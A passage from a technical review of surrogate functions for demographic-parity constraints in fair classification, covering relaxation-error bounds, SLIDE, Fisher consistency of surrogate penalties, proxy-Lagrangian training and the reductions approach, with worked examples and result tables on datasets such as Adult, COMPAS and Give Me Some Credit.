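Bendekgey and Sudderth conclude that some tolerance on the sigmoid gap guarantees that the actual parity gap meets its target. But to guarantee a parity gap of at most 0.03, the sigmoid gap would have to be −0.485 or lower, which means group B's average predicted probability would have to exceed group A's by at least 0.485. Even then, the inequality, like the convex upper bounds, would not limit how far the classifier favours group B.

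### The relaxation error, person by person

Yao and colleagues split the parity gap on the training data into a part that training can reduce through the surrogate and a part that it cannot:

$$\text{parity gap} = \text{surrogate gap} + \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)>0\}-g(f(x_i))\big] - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)>0\}-g(f(x_i))\big]$$

The last two terms are the relaxation error. In the eight-person example, the parity gap of −0.50 is the sum of the surrogate gap and the relaxation error, which are 0 and −0.50 for the linear surrogate, −0.12 and −0.38 for the sigmoid, and −0.49 and −0.01 at w = 5.

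With an unbounded surrogate, one extreme score can dominate these sums, so Yao and colleagues measured how common such scores are. They trained logistic regression with and without the covariance constraint and counted a test score as extreme if it was an outlier in a box plot. Extreme scores made up 7.61 percent of test scores on Adult, 5.12 percent on COMPAS and 0.82 percent on Bank. Almost all the people with extreme scores received a "yes", so these scores inflate the group averages rather than cancelling out. Most other scores were close to the threshold.

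A bounded surrogate has the opposite problem. The sigmoid nearly equals the indicator for people with extreme scores, and its largest errors, of up to ½, are for people close to the threshold.

### A bound for any classifier

If a surrogate is close to the indicator for every person, its gap must be close to the parity gap. Suppose g(f(x)) is within γ of the indicator for everyone in the data, and the surrogate gap is at most e in size. Each average in the relaxation error then lies between −γ and γ, so their difference is at most 2γ in size. It follows that

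$$|\text{parity gap}| \;\le\; e + 2\gamma$$

No smaller bound works in general. If everyone in group A has a positive score and g = 1 − γ, and everyone in group B has a negative score and g = γ, then the surrogate gap is 1 − 2γ and the parity gap is 1, a difference of 2γ.

In the eight-person example with w = 5, the people with scores of 1 and −1 have the largest error, γ = 0.0067. The surrogate gap has a magnitude of 0.490, so the bound is 0.503, just above the true gap's magnitude of 0.500.

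Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues gives a bound half as large, e/2 + γ. For the same eight people this bound is 0.252, which does not hold. The discrepancy arises because the proof in their appendix assumes a surrogate that satisfies g(−r) = −g(r), and so equals zero at a score of zero, as 2σ(wr) − 1 does. The general sigmoid as they define it equals ½ there. Moving from σ(wr) to 2σ(wr) − 1 doubles both the surrogate gap and the distance from the ideal value, so e/2 + γ on the stretched scale is e + 2γ on the original one. The argument is therefore correct for a surrogate with values between −1 and 1, but the printed theorem is wrong for the general sigmoid.

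Their second theorem allows some exceptions. With the scaling corrected and the exceptions counted by group, it becomes

$$|\text{parity gap}| \;\le\; e + 2\gamma + \frac12\left(\frac{k_A}{n_A}+\frac{k_B}{n_B}\right)$$

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of people for whom the sigmoid is off by more than γ. Ten exceptions in a group of 1,000 add 0.005, but ten in a group of 100 add 0.05. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the groups before training. In their experiments, copying members of the smaller group or dropping members of the larger one made the classifiers fairer, at some cost in accuracy.

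They also read the theorem as a reason to deal with extreme scores, but its exceptions are the people close to the threshold. At w = 16, the steepest curve they tried, the sigmoid differs from the indicator by more than 0.01 for everyone with a score between −0.29 and 0.29. If half of each group falls in that range, the exceptions alone add 0.5 to the bound.

Like Donini and colleagues' condition, this bound can be computed only after training. If training merely shrinks the scores towards zero, γ rises to ½ and the bound rises to 1.

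### Smaller gaps in practice

Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three datasets with a penalty on each surrogate. The table gives the average size of the parity gap on test data. The "balanced" columns refer to a second method, explained below.

| Surrogate | Adult | Adult, balanced | Bank | Bank, balanced | COMPAS | COMPAS, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | – | 0.192 | – | 0.281 | – |
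| Linear | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Hinge | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| General sigmoid | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

The general sigmoid had the smallest gap on all three datasets before balancing. The evidence is strongest on Adult, where its gap was half the linear surrogate's and the standard deviations were 0.010 and 0.020. On Bank, the standard deviations were 0.031 and 0.041, larger than the gaps. The general sigmoid was also 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the linear surrogate, so some of its advantage may come from a different trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It also had an extra setting, w, which the researchers chose from five values based on the gap on validation data.

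Extreme scores do not explain the pattern well. The general sigmoid reduced the linear surrogate's gap by only a quarter on COMPAS, which has many extreme scores. It reduced the gap by more than 60 percent on Bank, which has very few, although that figure is noisy.

The balanced-surrogate method tries to remove the relaxation error during training. It multiplies the surrogate for group B by a factor ρ and chooses ρ so that the surrogate gap equals the current parity gap:

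$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } g \text{ in group A} - \text{parity gap}}{\text{average of } g \text{ in group B}}$$

For the sigmoid in the eight-person example, ρ is (0.44 + 0.50)/0.56, or about 1.68. The method then retrains the classifier with the new surrogate, recalculates ρ, and mixes 90 percent of the new value with 10 percent of the old one. It stops when ρ changes by less than 0.01. If ρ falls to zero or below, the method sets it to 1 instead. For the linear surrogate in the example, ρ is undefined because group B's average is zero.

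Balancing reduced the gap in eight of nine cases with an unbounded surrogate and left the ninth unchanged. With the two sigmoids, it helped in three cases and hurt in three. Every change was smaller than the standard deviation of the results. Balancing could plausibly help the linear surrogate because the intercept no longer cancels out when ρ differs from 1, so the penalty can influence how many people receive a "yes". But the relaxation error is zero only for the classifier that determined ρ, and retraining produces a different one.

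Bendekgey and Sudderth report most of their results as curves of accuracy against fairness. On Adult and COMPAS, their surrogates performed about as well as existing methods. On the larger image and text datasets, the sigmoid was slightly less accurate than their other surrogates, which they attribute to extra local optima. They used a single train-test split for the neural networks, so small differences between those curves mean little.

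### SLIDE's guarantee for large samples

With SLIDE, only people whose scores lie between 0 and the width h contribute to the relaxation error. SLIDE counts each of them as less than a full "yes", so the error is at most the larger of the two groups' shares in that band. If 3 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B are in the band, the surrogate gap is within 0.05 of the parity gap.

Kim and colleagues let the band shrink as the sample grows. They call a training method fairness-consistent if, for any small margin, the probability that the population gap exceeds the tolerance by more than the margin goes to zero as the sample grows. The relaxation error and the sampling error must then both disappear. Their theorem limits the excess over the tolerance by a sum of four terms, up to a constant:

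- the slack that they add to the tolerance during training,
- the width h times a number M, which measures how much the SLIDE gap can differ from the parity gap per unit of width,
- the Rademacher complexity of the classifiers after SLIDE has transformed their scores, which measures how well they could fit random labels,
- a term of order √(ln n / n) for a sample of n people.

The band can therefore be as wide as a constant times √(ln n / n) without slowing convergence. With a constant of 1, that is about 0.03 for 10,000 people and 0.004 for a million.

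The guarantee's weakness is that M depends on the classifier that training returns. If many people's scores fall just above the threshold, M is large and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating M after training and rejecting the classifier if M times h exceeds 10 percent of its measured unfairness. No classifier in their experiments failed this check.

For deep neural networks, they also prove that the loss of SLIDE's classifier approaches that of the best classifier under the true constraint as the sample size n grows. The rate is n^(−s/(2s+d)), times a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and s measures the smoothness of the best classifier. With ten features and s = 2, this is n^(−1/7), so halving the bound requires about 128 times as much data, even without the logarithmic factor. The theorem gives no useful numerical bound for a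 dataset like Adult.

Their experiments used networks with one hidden layer, with penalty weights chosen so that all methods had similar accuracy. The table shows the parity gaps on test data, averaged over three random splits. In the Law dataset, the groups are defined by race. The last column shows results for training that started from the hinge solution.

| Dataset | Covariance | Linear | Hinge | SLIDE | SLIDE from hinge |
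|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Bank | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Law | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

SLIDE had the smallest gap on every dataset, but its lead over the hinge was never more than 0.006. The covariance and linear surrogates measure the same quantity up to a constant, yet their results on Bank differ by 0.013, so details of training evidently matter at least as much here as the choice between SLIDE and the hinge.

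### Limiting the density near the threshold

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on intersectional fairness, gives an explicit bound. Intersectional fairness defines groups by several attributes at once, such as sex, race and age, and compares each group with everyone else. The classifier outputs a probability q, with the threshold at ½, and the surrogate is σ((q − ½)/T), where the smoothing temperature T is the inverse of steepness.

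Suppose that within a distance d of the threshold, the density of q is at most L in both populations. In other words, any narrow interval of width v there contains at most a share Lv of the people. Then

$$|\text{surrogate gap} - \text{parity gap}| \;\le\; 4LT\ln 2 + 2e^{-d/T}$$

The proof starts from the difference between the sigmoid and the indicator, which is σ(−u/T) at a distance u from the threshold. Integrating this error over both sides of the threshold, with density at most L, gives at most 2LT ln 2 for one population. Anyone further than d from the threshold has an error of at most e^(−d/T). Doubling both terms covers the two populations.

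With L = 2 and d = 0.1, the bound is about 0.056 at T = 0.01 and about 0.006 at T = 0.001. Unlike the e + 2γ bound, this bound allows some people to be right at the threshold, as long as there are few of them.

The paper also proves that average probabilities without this extra smoothing can fail almost completely. If everyone in one group has a probability just above ½ and everyone in the other has one just below, the averages are nearly equal but the parity gap is 1. No constant multiplier fixes this for all cases. When q is the sigmoid of the score, these averages are the plain sigmoid surrogate, so the result applies to that surrogate too.

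The full method, SAFER, penalises differences in opportunity mainly where they exceed what chance could explain. To test the effect of smoothing on its own, the researchers replaced the smoothed decisions with raw probabilities. On Adult, this raised the log-loss by about 0.14 at the same small amount of statistically supported unfairness. Raw probabilities also gave a worse trade-off on COMPAS.

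The density assumption concerns the population and the trained classifier, so nobody can verify it before training. Training may even make it less likely to hold. *Fair and Accurate Regression* found that models trained under a constraint on the true metric tend to put many people's scores very close to the threshold. A steep surrogate is nearly the true metric, so constraining it may have the same effect.

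### When training stops at a local optimum

The e + 2γ bound and the density bound hold for any classifier that meets their conditions, regardless of how training found it. The fairness part of SLIDE's guarantee is similar. Kim and colleagues state it for the classifier with the lowest training loss, but Rademacher complexity covers a whole family of classifiers at once, so the guarantee also applies to a local optimum that satisfies the SLIDE constraint if its M is small.

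None of this ensures that training will find such a classifier, or that the classifier will be accurate. SLIDE's accuracy guarantee applies only to the classifier with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the constraint, and gradient methods may not find it when the surrogate is non-convex. Bendekgey and Sudderth acknowledge that their strongest guarantees also concern global minima, and that training could stop at a much worse classifier. If training uses a penalty instead of a constraint, a local optimum may not even have a small surrogate gap.

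A steep sigmoid makes this more likely, because its slope shrinks as it gets closer to the indicator. If the sigmoid differs from the indicator by γ at a person's score, its slope there is wγ(1 − γ). If we multiply the eight scores by 3 and keep w = 5, γ is about 0.0000003 and the surrogate gap is almost exactly −0.50, so the penalty measures the unfairness correctly. But no slope is larger than 0.000002, so the penalty barely changes the classifier during training.

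The one-sided surrogates, the tangent and SLIDE, also have no slope below the threshold, so their gradients don't directly raise the score of anyone the classifier currently rejects. With SLIDE, only people with scores between 0 and h affect the penalty's gradient.

The starting point can therefore matter. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, SLIDE's gap on Law was 0.008 from random starting points and 0.014 from the hinge solution. They conclude, based partly on their results for individual fairness, that SLIDE is not sensitive to the starting point. But they also trained from several random starts and kept the fairest model among those with similar accuracy. They selected that model using the measured gap in decisions, so the good results come partly from this selection and not from the surrogate alone.

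## When a surrogate penalty is statistically sound

The failures described so far mostly concern the value of a surrogate gap. A penalty may not need an accurate value, because training only minimises it together with the loss. The classifier that minimises the surrogate objective must still make the right decisions. Song and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it does for several common convex surrogates, including the covariance that performed badly as a constraint. Their result is the best theoretical case for convex surrogates so far, but it assumes that λ is fixed and that the classifier can take any form.

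### The best decisions at a given λ

The theorem builds on an objective from Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*. If both kinds of error cost the same, minimising it is equivalent to minimising

$$\tfrac12 \times \text{error rate} \;+\; \lambda\,\pi(1-\pi)\times \text{parity gap}$$

where π is group A's share of the population (p in earlier sections). The penalty is signed, as in SearchFair, so a positive λ pushes decisions in favour of group B and a negative λ in favour of group A. Menon and Williamson allow both signs. Song and colleagues use only λ ≥ 0, so the user has to label the groups so that A is the one that needs a lower selection rate.

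For people with features x, let η(x) be the share whose true label is positive, and let η̄(x) be the share who belong to group A. (In the section on upper and lower bounds, η stood for the second of these.) Changing the decision for these people from "no" to "yes" changes the first term by ½ − η and the second by λ(η̄ − π), before weighting by how common the features are. The best decision is therefore "yes" when

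$$D = \eta - \tfrac12 - \lambda(\bar\eta-\pi) \;>\; 0$$

Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, among people who share a particular set of features, 60 percent have a positive label and 80 percent belong to group A. Then D = 0.1 − 0.3λ, so the best decision is "yes" up to a λ of one third and "no" above it.

### Three conditions on the slopes

In practice, training replaces the error rate with a convex loss and the parity gap with a surrogate gap. Song and colleagues call such a pair fairness-aware Fisher consistent if, wherever D is not zero, the lowest value of the surrogate objective that a wrong decision can reach is strictly above the lowest value overall. Any classifier that minimises the surrogate objective over the whole population then makes the best decision for the true objective, at the same λ, for everyone whose D is not zero. For people with D = 0, both decisions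 are equally good. This condition extends the classical calibration of losses to an objective with a penalty.

Whether a pair is consistent depends only on slopes at a score of zero. Let ℓ₊(t) and ℓ₋(t) be the losses at score t for people with positive and negative labels, and let r_A(t) and r_B(t) be the penalties for members of each group, before multiplication by λ. For the parity gap and equal error costs, the three conditions are:

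1. ℓ₊′(0) < ℓ₋′(0). Raising a score above zero must be better for the loss if the person's label is positive than if it is negative.
2. ℓ₋′(0) − ℓ₊′(0) = r_A′(0) − r_B′(0). The difference in slope between the two labels must equal the difference in slope between the two groups. This sets the exchange rate between accuracy and fairness.
3. ½(ℓ₊′(0) + ℓ₋′(0)) + λ(π r_A′(0) + (1 − π) r_B′(0)) = 0. The surrogate objective must be flat at zero for people with η = ½ and η̄ = π, because either decision is equally good for them.

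Together, these conditions make the slope of the surrogate objective at zero a negative multiple of D. If D is positive, the objective falls as the score rises above zero, and because the objective is convex, its minimum is at a positive score. If D is negative, the minimum is at a negative score.

The first and third conditions have counterparts in classical theory, but the second is new and easy to break by accident. The logistic loss has slopes of −½ and ½ at zero, a difference of 1, while the exponential and hinge losses have slopes of −1 and 1, a difference of 2. If a user replaces the logistic loss with either of these without doubling a linear penalty that was scaled for the logistic loss, the decisions will be optimal for λ/2 instead of λ.

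The theorem assumes that the average objective is strictly convex in the score. The hinge loss does not meet this assumption, so Song and colleagues prove its consistency separately. They also give conditions for the opportunity gap, and in all their examples these reduce to almost the same three conditions. A pair that breaks the conditions can still give the right decisions in a particular population, but not for every combination of η and η̄.

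### The logistic loss with a linear surrogate

For the linear surrogate, the penalty is (1 − π)t for a member of group A and −πt for a member of group B. Its average over the population is π(1 − π) times the difference between the two groups' average scores, which is the covariance that Zafar and colleagues constrain. The slopes differ by 1, as they do for the logistic loss, and all three conditions hold.

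The solution can also be calculated directly. For people with given η and η̄, the average objective at score t is

$$\ln(1+e^{t}) - S\,t, \qquad S = \eta - \lambda(\bar\eta - \pi)$$

Setting its slope to zero gives the optimal score:

$$\sigma(t) = \eta - \lambda(\bar\eta-\pi)$$

The sigmoid is above ½ exactly when the score is positive, so the decision is "yes" when η − λ(η̄ − π) is above ½, which is the same rule as D > 0. Without a penalty, logistic regression that can take any form predicts a probability of η for each set of people. The penalty shifts this probability by the amount that appears in the best rule.

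In the example with 60 percent positive labels and 80 percent from group A, a λ of 0.2 gives a predicted probability of 0.54 and a score of 0.16, so the decision is "yes". A λ of 0.5 gives 0.45 and a score of −0.20, so the decision is "no". Each is the best decision for the true objective at that value of λ.

### How close to the optimum is close enough

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum. For classifiers that come close, Song and colleagues prove a calibration inequality:

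$$\psi(\text{true objective} - \text{its minimum}) \;\le\; \text{surrogate objective} - \text{its minimum}$$

Here ψ depends on the loss, the penalty and λ. For convex objectives, it can be inverted exactly when the pair is consistent, and the true excess then goes to zero as the surrogate excess does. For the logistic loss with a linear surrogate,

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = (\tfrac12+\varepsilon)\ln(1+2\varepsilon) + (\tfrac12-\varepsilon)\ln(1-2\varepsilon) \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon^2$$

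so the excess of the true objective is at most the square root of half the surrogate excess. A surrogate excess of 0.02 limits the true excess to 0.10, and one of 0.0002 limits it to 0.01. The hinge loss has a stronger guarantee in the symmetric case that the paper works out, where the true excess is never larger than the surrogate excess.

These limits apply to a weighted sum of errors and unfairness. With equally large groups and λ = 0.6, the weight on the parity gap is 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15. A classifier with a true excess of 0.10 can therefore have a parity gap 0.67 larger than the best classifier's, even if both make equally many errors. With an excess of 0.01, the gap can still be 0.067 larger.

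### The ceiling on λ

The formula for the optimal score works only if η − λ(η̄ − π) lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the sigmoid only takes values in that range. Suppose the two groups are the same size overall, but in one set of people 80 percent belong to group A and 10 percent have a positive label. At λ = 0.5, the formula gives these people a probability of 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. Lowering their scores by another 1 then always reduces their average objective by about 0.05 more, so no optimum exists.

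The ceiling on λ is the largest value that avoids this for everyone:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min\left\{\inf_{\bar\eta(x)>\pi}\frac{\eta(x)}{\bar\eta(x)-\pi},\;\; \inf_{\bar\eta(x)<\pi}\frac{1-\eta(x)}{\pi-\bar\eta(x)}\right\}$$

In the example, these people alone lower the ceiling to 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, so one small set of people can determine the ceiling for the whole population. Bendekgey and Sudderth's limit for a yes-or-no feature is the same ratio with λ scaled differently. In the previous section's case, where 10 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B had the feature, their limit was 0.125. With equally large groups, the first ratio above is 0.5 for people with the feature, and multiplying it by π(1 − π) = ¼ also gives 0.125.

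The ceiling on λ can be zero if the classifier is flexible enough to give each person in the training data a separate score. For a member of group A with a negative label, the logistic loss and the penalty both fall as the score falls. At any positive λ, only regularisation or a less flexible classifier can prevent the score from falling without limit.

The true objective places no upper limit on λ, because error rates and parity gaps are bounded. The limit arises when a linear penalty is combined with a loss that grows no faster than linearly. The exponential loss grows faster, and Song and colleagues show that the objective pairing it with a penalty for the opportunity gap has an optimum at every λ, provided no set of people has only positive or only negative labels.

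Menon and Williamson avoid the problem by leaving the penalty out of training. They estimate η and η̄ with two separate logistic regressions and insert the estimates into the rule D > 0. Changing λ then requires no retraining. On German credit data, this method was generally competitive with the covariance constraint.

### The simulation

Song and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two features, equally common labels and 51 percent of people in one group. They limited both features to values between −6 and 6, because the ceiling would be zero if the features were unbounded. With these limits, the ceiling was 1.1808.

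They trained on 20,000 people with λ = 0.6 and repeated the experiment 20 times. They then varied the relative cost of the two kinds of error, the group share in the penalty, and λ, one at a time. The excess of the true objective was lowest at the values the theory prescribes and increased in both directions. It stayed small for λ below 1.1808 but rose steeply above that. A second simulation, with the exponential loss and the opportunity gap, showed the same pattern but had no such ceiling on λ.

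This is good evidence that the theory describes the optimum correctly, but the classifiers had an unusual advantage. Their inputs were the true values of η and η̄, which nobody knows in practice, and the best decision boundary is a straight line in those two quantities. The experiment also measured the combined objective, so a small excess does not mean the parity gap was small.

### Why the same surrogate fails as a constraint

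The linear surrogate is consistent as a penalty, but as a constraint it left a parity gap of 0.21 on CelebA. These results are compatible, for a reason that can be inferred from the theorem but that Song and colleagues do not prove. Minimising a loss under a surrogate constraint gives the same classifier as minimising it with a surrogate penalty at some λ. The user chooses λ when using a penalty, but a zero-tolerance constraint sets it to whatever value equalises the groups' average scores, which may not be the value that equalises their selection rates.

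Suppose each group makes up half the population and contains two equally common kinds of people. The shares with positive labels are 80 and 60 percent in group A, and 70 and 30 percent in group B. The features reveal the group, so η̄ is 1 in group A and 0 in group B. The optimal predicted probability is then η − λ/2 in group A and η + λ/2 in group B:

| λ | Probabilities in group A | Probabilities in group B | Difference in average scores | Parity gap |
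|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.186 | 0.707, 0.507 | 0.793, 0.393 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.45 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.95, 0.55 | −1.78 | −0.50 |

In every row, the decisions are the best possible for the true objective at that λ, as the theorem guarantees. A constraint of equal average scores picks out the second row, whose classifier makes the same decisions as the one without a penalty and so selects everyone in group A and half of group B. Any λ between 0.2 and 0.4 gives parity, but a strict constraint rules out those classifiers because their average scores differ. At λ = 0.5, below the ceiling of 0.6, the gap is as large as it was without a penalty, but it favours the other group.

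Consistency therefore supports using the surrogate for training. Varying λ leads to classifiers with the best trade-offs between errors and the parity gap, and one of them may have the desired gap. But the surrogate's value doesn't identify that classifier, so it can't certify that a classifier has the desired gap.

*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) starts from a limit on the parity gap itself. If the most accurate classifier already meets the limit, it needs no adjustment. Otherwise, the best classifier raises the threshold for the group with the higher selection rate and lowers it for the other, which brings the two rates closer. The size of these shifts depends on the selection rates, not on average scores.

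Kim and colleagues had already noted that the hinge function is consistent when used as a loss, but that this would not carry over to a hinge constraint. Even with unlimited data, the hinge constraint may allow a different set of classifiers than the fairness constraint it replaces.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether choosing a better tolerance could solve the problem. On a toy dataset with two features, they compared the linear classifiers that satisfied a true individual-fairness constraint with those that satisfied a surrogate version. For each true tolerance, they picked the surrogate tolerance that made the two sets most similar. The mismatch for the hinge grew as the true tolerance rose towards 0.3, while for SLIDE it stayed low. This experiment used a different definition of fairness, but it suggests that adjusting the tolerance cannot always correct a surrogate constraint.

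The theorem also requires a classifier that can take any form. In the original eight-person example, the linear penalty has no effect on classifiers of the form θx + b, although the true objective differs between them. When the classifier is restricted in this way, even a consistent surrogate may not lead towards the best decisions.

### Predicting credit defaults

Song and colleagues also applied the method to Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The task is to predict who will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. About 6.7 percent of borrowers did. The groups are people under 25 and everyone else. The researchers used age to calculate the penalty during training but did not give it to the classifier as an input.

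A "yes" here is a prediction of default, so the opportunity gap is the difference in how often the classifier flags younger and older borrowers who did default. It does not measure whether creditworthy people in the two groups have the same chance of getting a loan.

An ordinary support vector machine flagged none of the defaulters, so its opportunity gap was zero, but it was useless to a lender. The researchers therefore weighted a missed default four times as heavily as a false alarm. The classifier then missed 64 percent of defaulters and had an opportunity gap of 0.127. They added a linear penalty and trained with a range of λ values, using five-fold cross-validation so that every prediction was for someone outside the training data.

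| Classifier | λ | Size of the opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0 | 0.127 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9 | 0.0015 |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 0.489 |
| Logistic regression | about 0.4 | 0.0051 |

At λ = 0.9, the penalty nearly eliminated the support vector machine's gap with no measurable increase in average cost, which was 0.0399 with the penalty and 0.0401 without it. Flagging nobody would give an average cost of about 0.053.

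Heavier penalties then widened the gap, which at λ = 2 was almost four times as large as with no penalty. The cost also rose once λ passed 1.1. Song and colleagues explain that the hinge loss can counteract the penalty only up to a fixed strength, while the linear penalty's influence grows in proportion to λ. Beyond that point, the penalty keeps raising younger borrowers' scores, and the theorem no longer applies. They give no numerical limit for this dataset, and calculating one would require the unknown values of η and η̄.

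Someone who watched only the signed penalty during training would have had no reason to stop at 0.9.

The best λ also depended on the model. In logistic regression the gap crossed zero at a λ of about 0.4, and the cost rose noticeably at higher values. If both methods were consistent and could produce any classifier, the same λ should close the gap in both, because the best decisions at a given λ do not depend on the loss. The difference could come from the restricted form of the classifiers or from the scaling of the losses. A λ that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

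Song and colleagues found the good values of λ by measuring the true opportunity gap across the whole range. The SearchFair method of Lohaus and colleagues similarly uses the measured gap to guide its search. Song and colleagues used the same predictions to choose λ and to calculate the reported gap, and few of the defaulters were under 25, so the figure of 0.0015 is less precise than it looks.

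## Training on the parity gap itself, and the sampling error that remains

SearchFair counts decisions after each round of training, and Song and colleagues measured the opportunity gap after training at each λ. Other methods count decisions during training, or make each decision a variable in the optimisation problem. These methods are meant to bring the parity gap on the training data within the tolerance, however large a surrogate's relaxation error is. The sampling error remains, and constraining the exact gap may increase it.

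### A surrogate for the gradient, a count for the weight

Constrained training can be set up as a game between two players. The first chooses the parameters θ to minimise the loss plus a weighted sum of constraint violations. The second chooses the weights to maximise that sum, shifting weight onto the constraints that the current classifier violates. Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the first player needs gradients of the violations, while the second needs just their sizes, which can be found by counting decisions.

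They therefore give the players different objectives, called proxy-Lagrangians. With a single constraint, let v be the true violation, ṽ a surrogate that has usable gradients and is never below v, and w₀ and w₁ two weights that add up to 1. The first player minimises the expression on the left, and the second maximises the one on the right:

$$w_0\cdot\text{loss}(\theta)+w_1\,\tilde v(\theta) \qquad\qquad w_1\,v(\theta)$$

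In the original eight-person example, group A has the scores 3, −1, −1 and −1, and group B has 1, 1, 1 and −3. Suppose the classifier may favour group B by at most 0.05, and ṽ uses the hinge function. One round then goes as follows:

1. Both weights start at 0.5.
2. The hinge version of the gap is 2, so ṽ is 1.95. Its gradient pushes the three scores of 1 in group B down and the three scores of −1 in group A up. The scores 3 and −3 lie on the flat part of the hinge and have no influence.
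3. Counting the same classifier's decisions gives selection rates of 75 and 25 percent, so v is 0.45.
4. The first player takes a gradient step on half the loss plus half of ṽ. The second multiplies w₁ by exp(0.5 × 0.45), using a step size of 1, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This raises w₁ from 0.50 to 0.56.

With several constraints, the algorithm stores the weights in a matrix. The proof needs this to ensure that the second player could not have gained much by consistently swapping one constraint for another.

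Suppose two of group B's scores later drop from 1 to −0.1. Both selection rates are now 25 percent, so w₁ starts to fall. The hinge version of the gap is still 1.45, so a second player who relied on it would keep raising w₁.

Cotter and colleagues compared the two versions on the Adult dataset. They trained linear classifiers with one requirement for each of four overlapping groups. Among people with positive labels, the group's selection rate had to be at least 95 percent of the overall rate. The table shows the test error and each group's test-set rate as a percentage of the overall rate.

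| Method | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Hinge for gradients only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

Training with the hinge for both players exceeded the fairness requirement and reduced accuracy. Training with true counts did not measurably reduce accuracy. It met the requirement exactly on the training data but narrowly missed it for two groups on the test data.

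### Why training returns several classifiers

The two players may never settle on one classifier. Leaving the surrogate aside, suppose the limit on the parity gap is 0.05 and training can reach only two classifiers. The first has an error rate of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, and the second has an error rate of 0.20 and no gap. While w₁ is less than half of w₀, the first classifier has the lower weighted sum, but its counted gap exceeds the limit, so w₁ rises. Once w₁ exceeds half of w₀, the second classifier has the lower sum, and its gap is below the limit, so w₁ falls again.

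A randomised classifier resolves the cycle. If it uses the first classifier with probability ¼ and the second with probability ¾, its expected gap is exactly 0.05 and its expected error is 0.175, lower than the second classifier's.

The guarantee of Cotter and colleagues concerns a random draw from the classifiers of all rounds, with probabilities proportional to w₀ in each round. Let w̄₀ be the average of w₀. For every constraint,

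$$\text{expected true violation} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\bar w_0}$$

If the loss and the surrogates are convex, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The expected loss is also close to that of the best classifier that satisfies the surrogate constraints. Afterwards, a linear program finds the best mixture of the saved classifiers, using at most one more classifier than there are constraints. On the Adult dataset, this step reduced 100 saved classifiers to 3.

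Much of this guarantee is empty when convex surrogates are used to limit the parity gap in both directions. As the section on upper and lower bounds showed, no classifier satisfies both surrogate constraints at any tolerance below 1, so there is no classifier to compare the loss with. The theorem's lower limit on w̄₀ also requires a classifier that satisfies the surrogate constraints with some margin. Without one, w̄₀ could approach zero and the limit on the violation could become useless. A steep, non-convex upper bound can avoid the contradiction, but the convergence proof for gradient steps then does not apply. Cotter and colleagues say that their practical procedure has no guarantee for non-convex problems.

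Randomisation can also give different decisions to two applicants with identical features. Cotter and colleagues suggest combining the classifiers by averaging or voting when this is unacceptable, but the guarantee doesn't cover the combined classifier. In the example above, a weighted vote would always follow the second classifier and lose the gain in accuracy.

### A sequence of weighted problems

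*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* also uses a game between a classifier and constraint weights, but leaves the training itself to any algorithm that can handle different costs for different people. Suppose group A makes up 40 percent of the data and currently has the higher selection rate. The method might add 0.3 to the cost of every "yes" in group A and subtract 0.2 from the cost of every "yes" in group B:

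| Group | True label | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Equivalent training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.3 | 1 | "yes" with weight 0.7 |
| A | negative | 1.3 | 0 | "no" with weight 1.3 |
| B | positive | −0.2 | 1 | "yes" with weight 1.2 |
| B | negative | 0.8 | 0 | "no" with weight 0.8 |

The average cost is then exactly the error rate plus 0.12 times the parity gap, because 0.3 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.6 are both 0.12. After each round, the method counts the new classifier's decisions, adjusts the costs and trains again. It returns a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

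These costs contain no surrogate, but the inner learner may still use one. The theorems assume a learner that minimises the weighted number of mistakes, while the experiments used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees. With logistic regression, the weights in the table multiply the logistic loss. The result is the same training problem as Bendekgey and Sudderth's log-sigmoid penalty for the parity gap with λ = 0.12, as long as no weight becomes negative. If the extra cost in group A rose above 1, the method would instead relabel that group's positive examples as "no".

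The inner surrogate therefore influences which classifiers the method can find, as in SearchFair. If minimizing the surrogate never produces the best classifier for the current costs, the theorems' bounds on error and unfairness no longer apply. But the method still measures the gap by counting decisions, so a mixture that misses its target on the training data does not appear fair.

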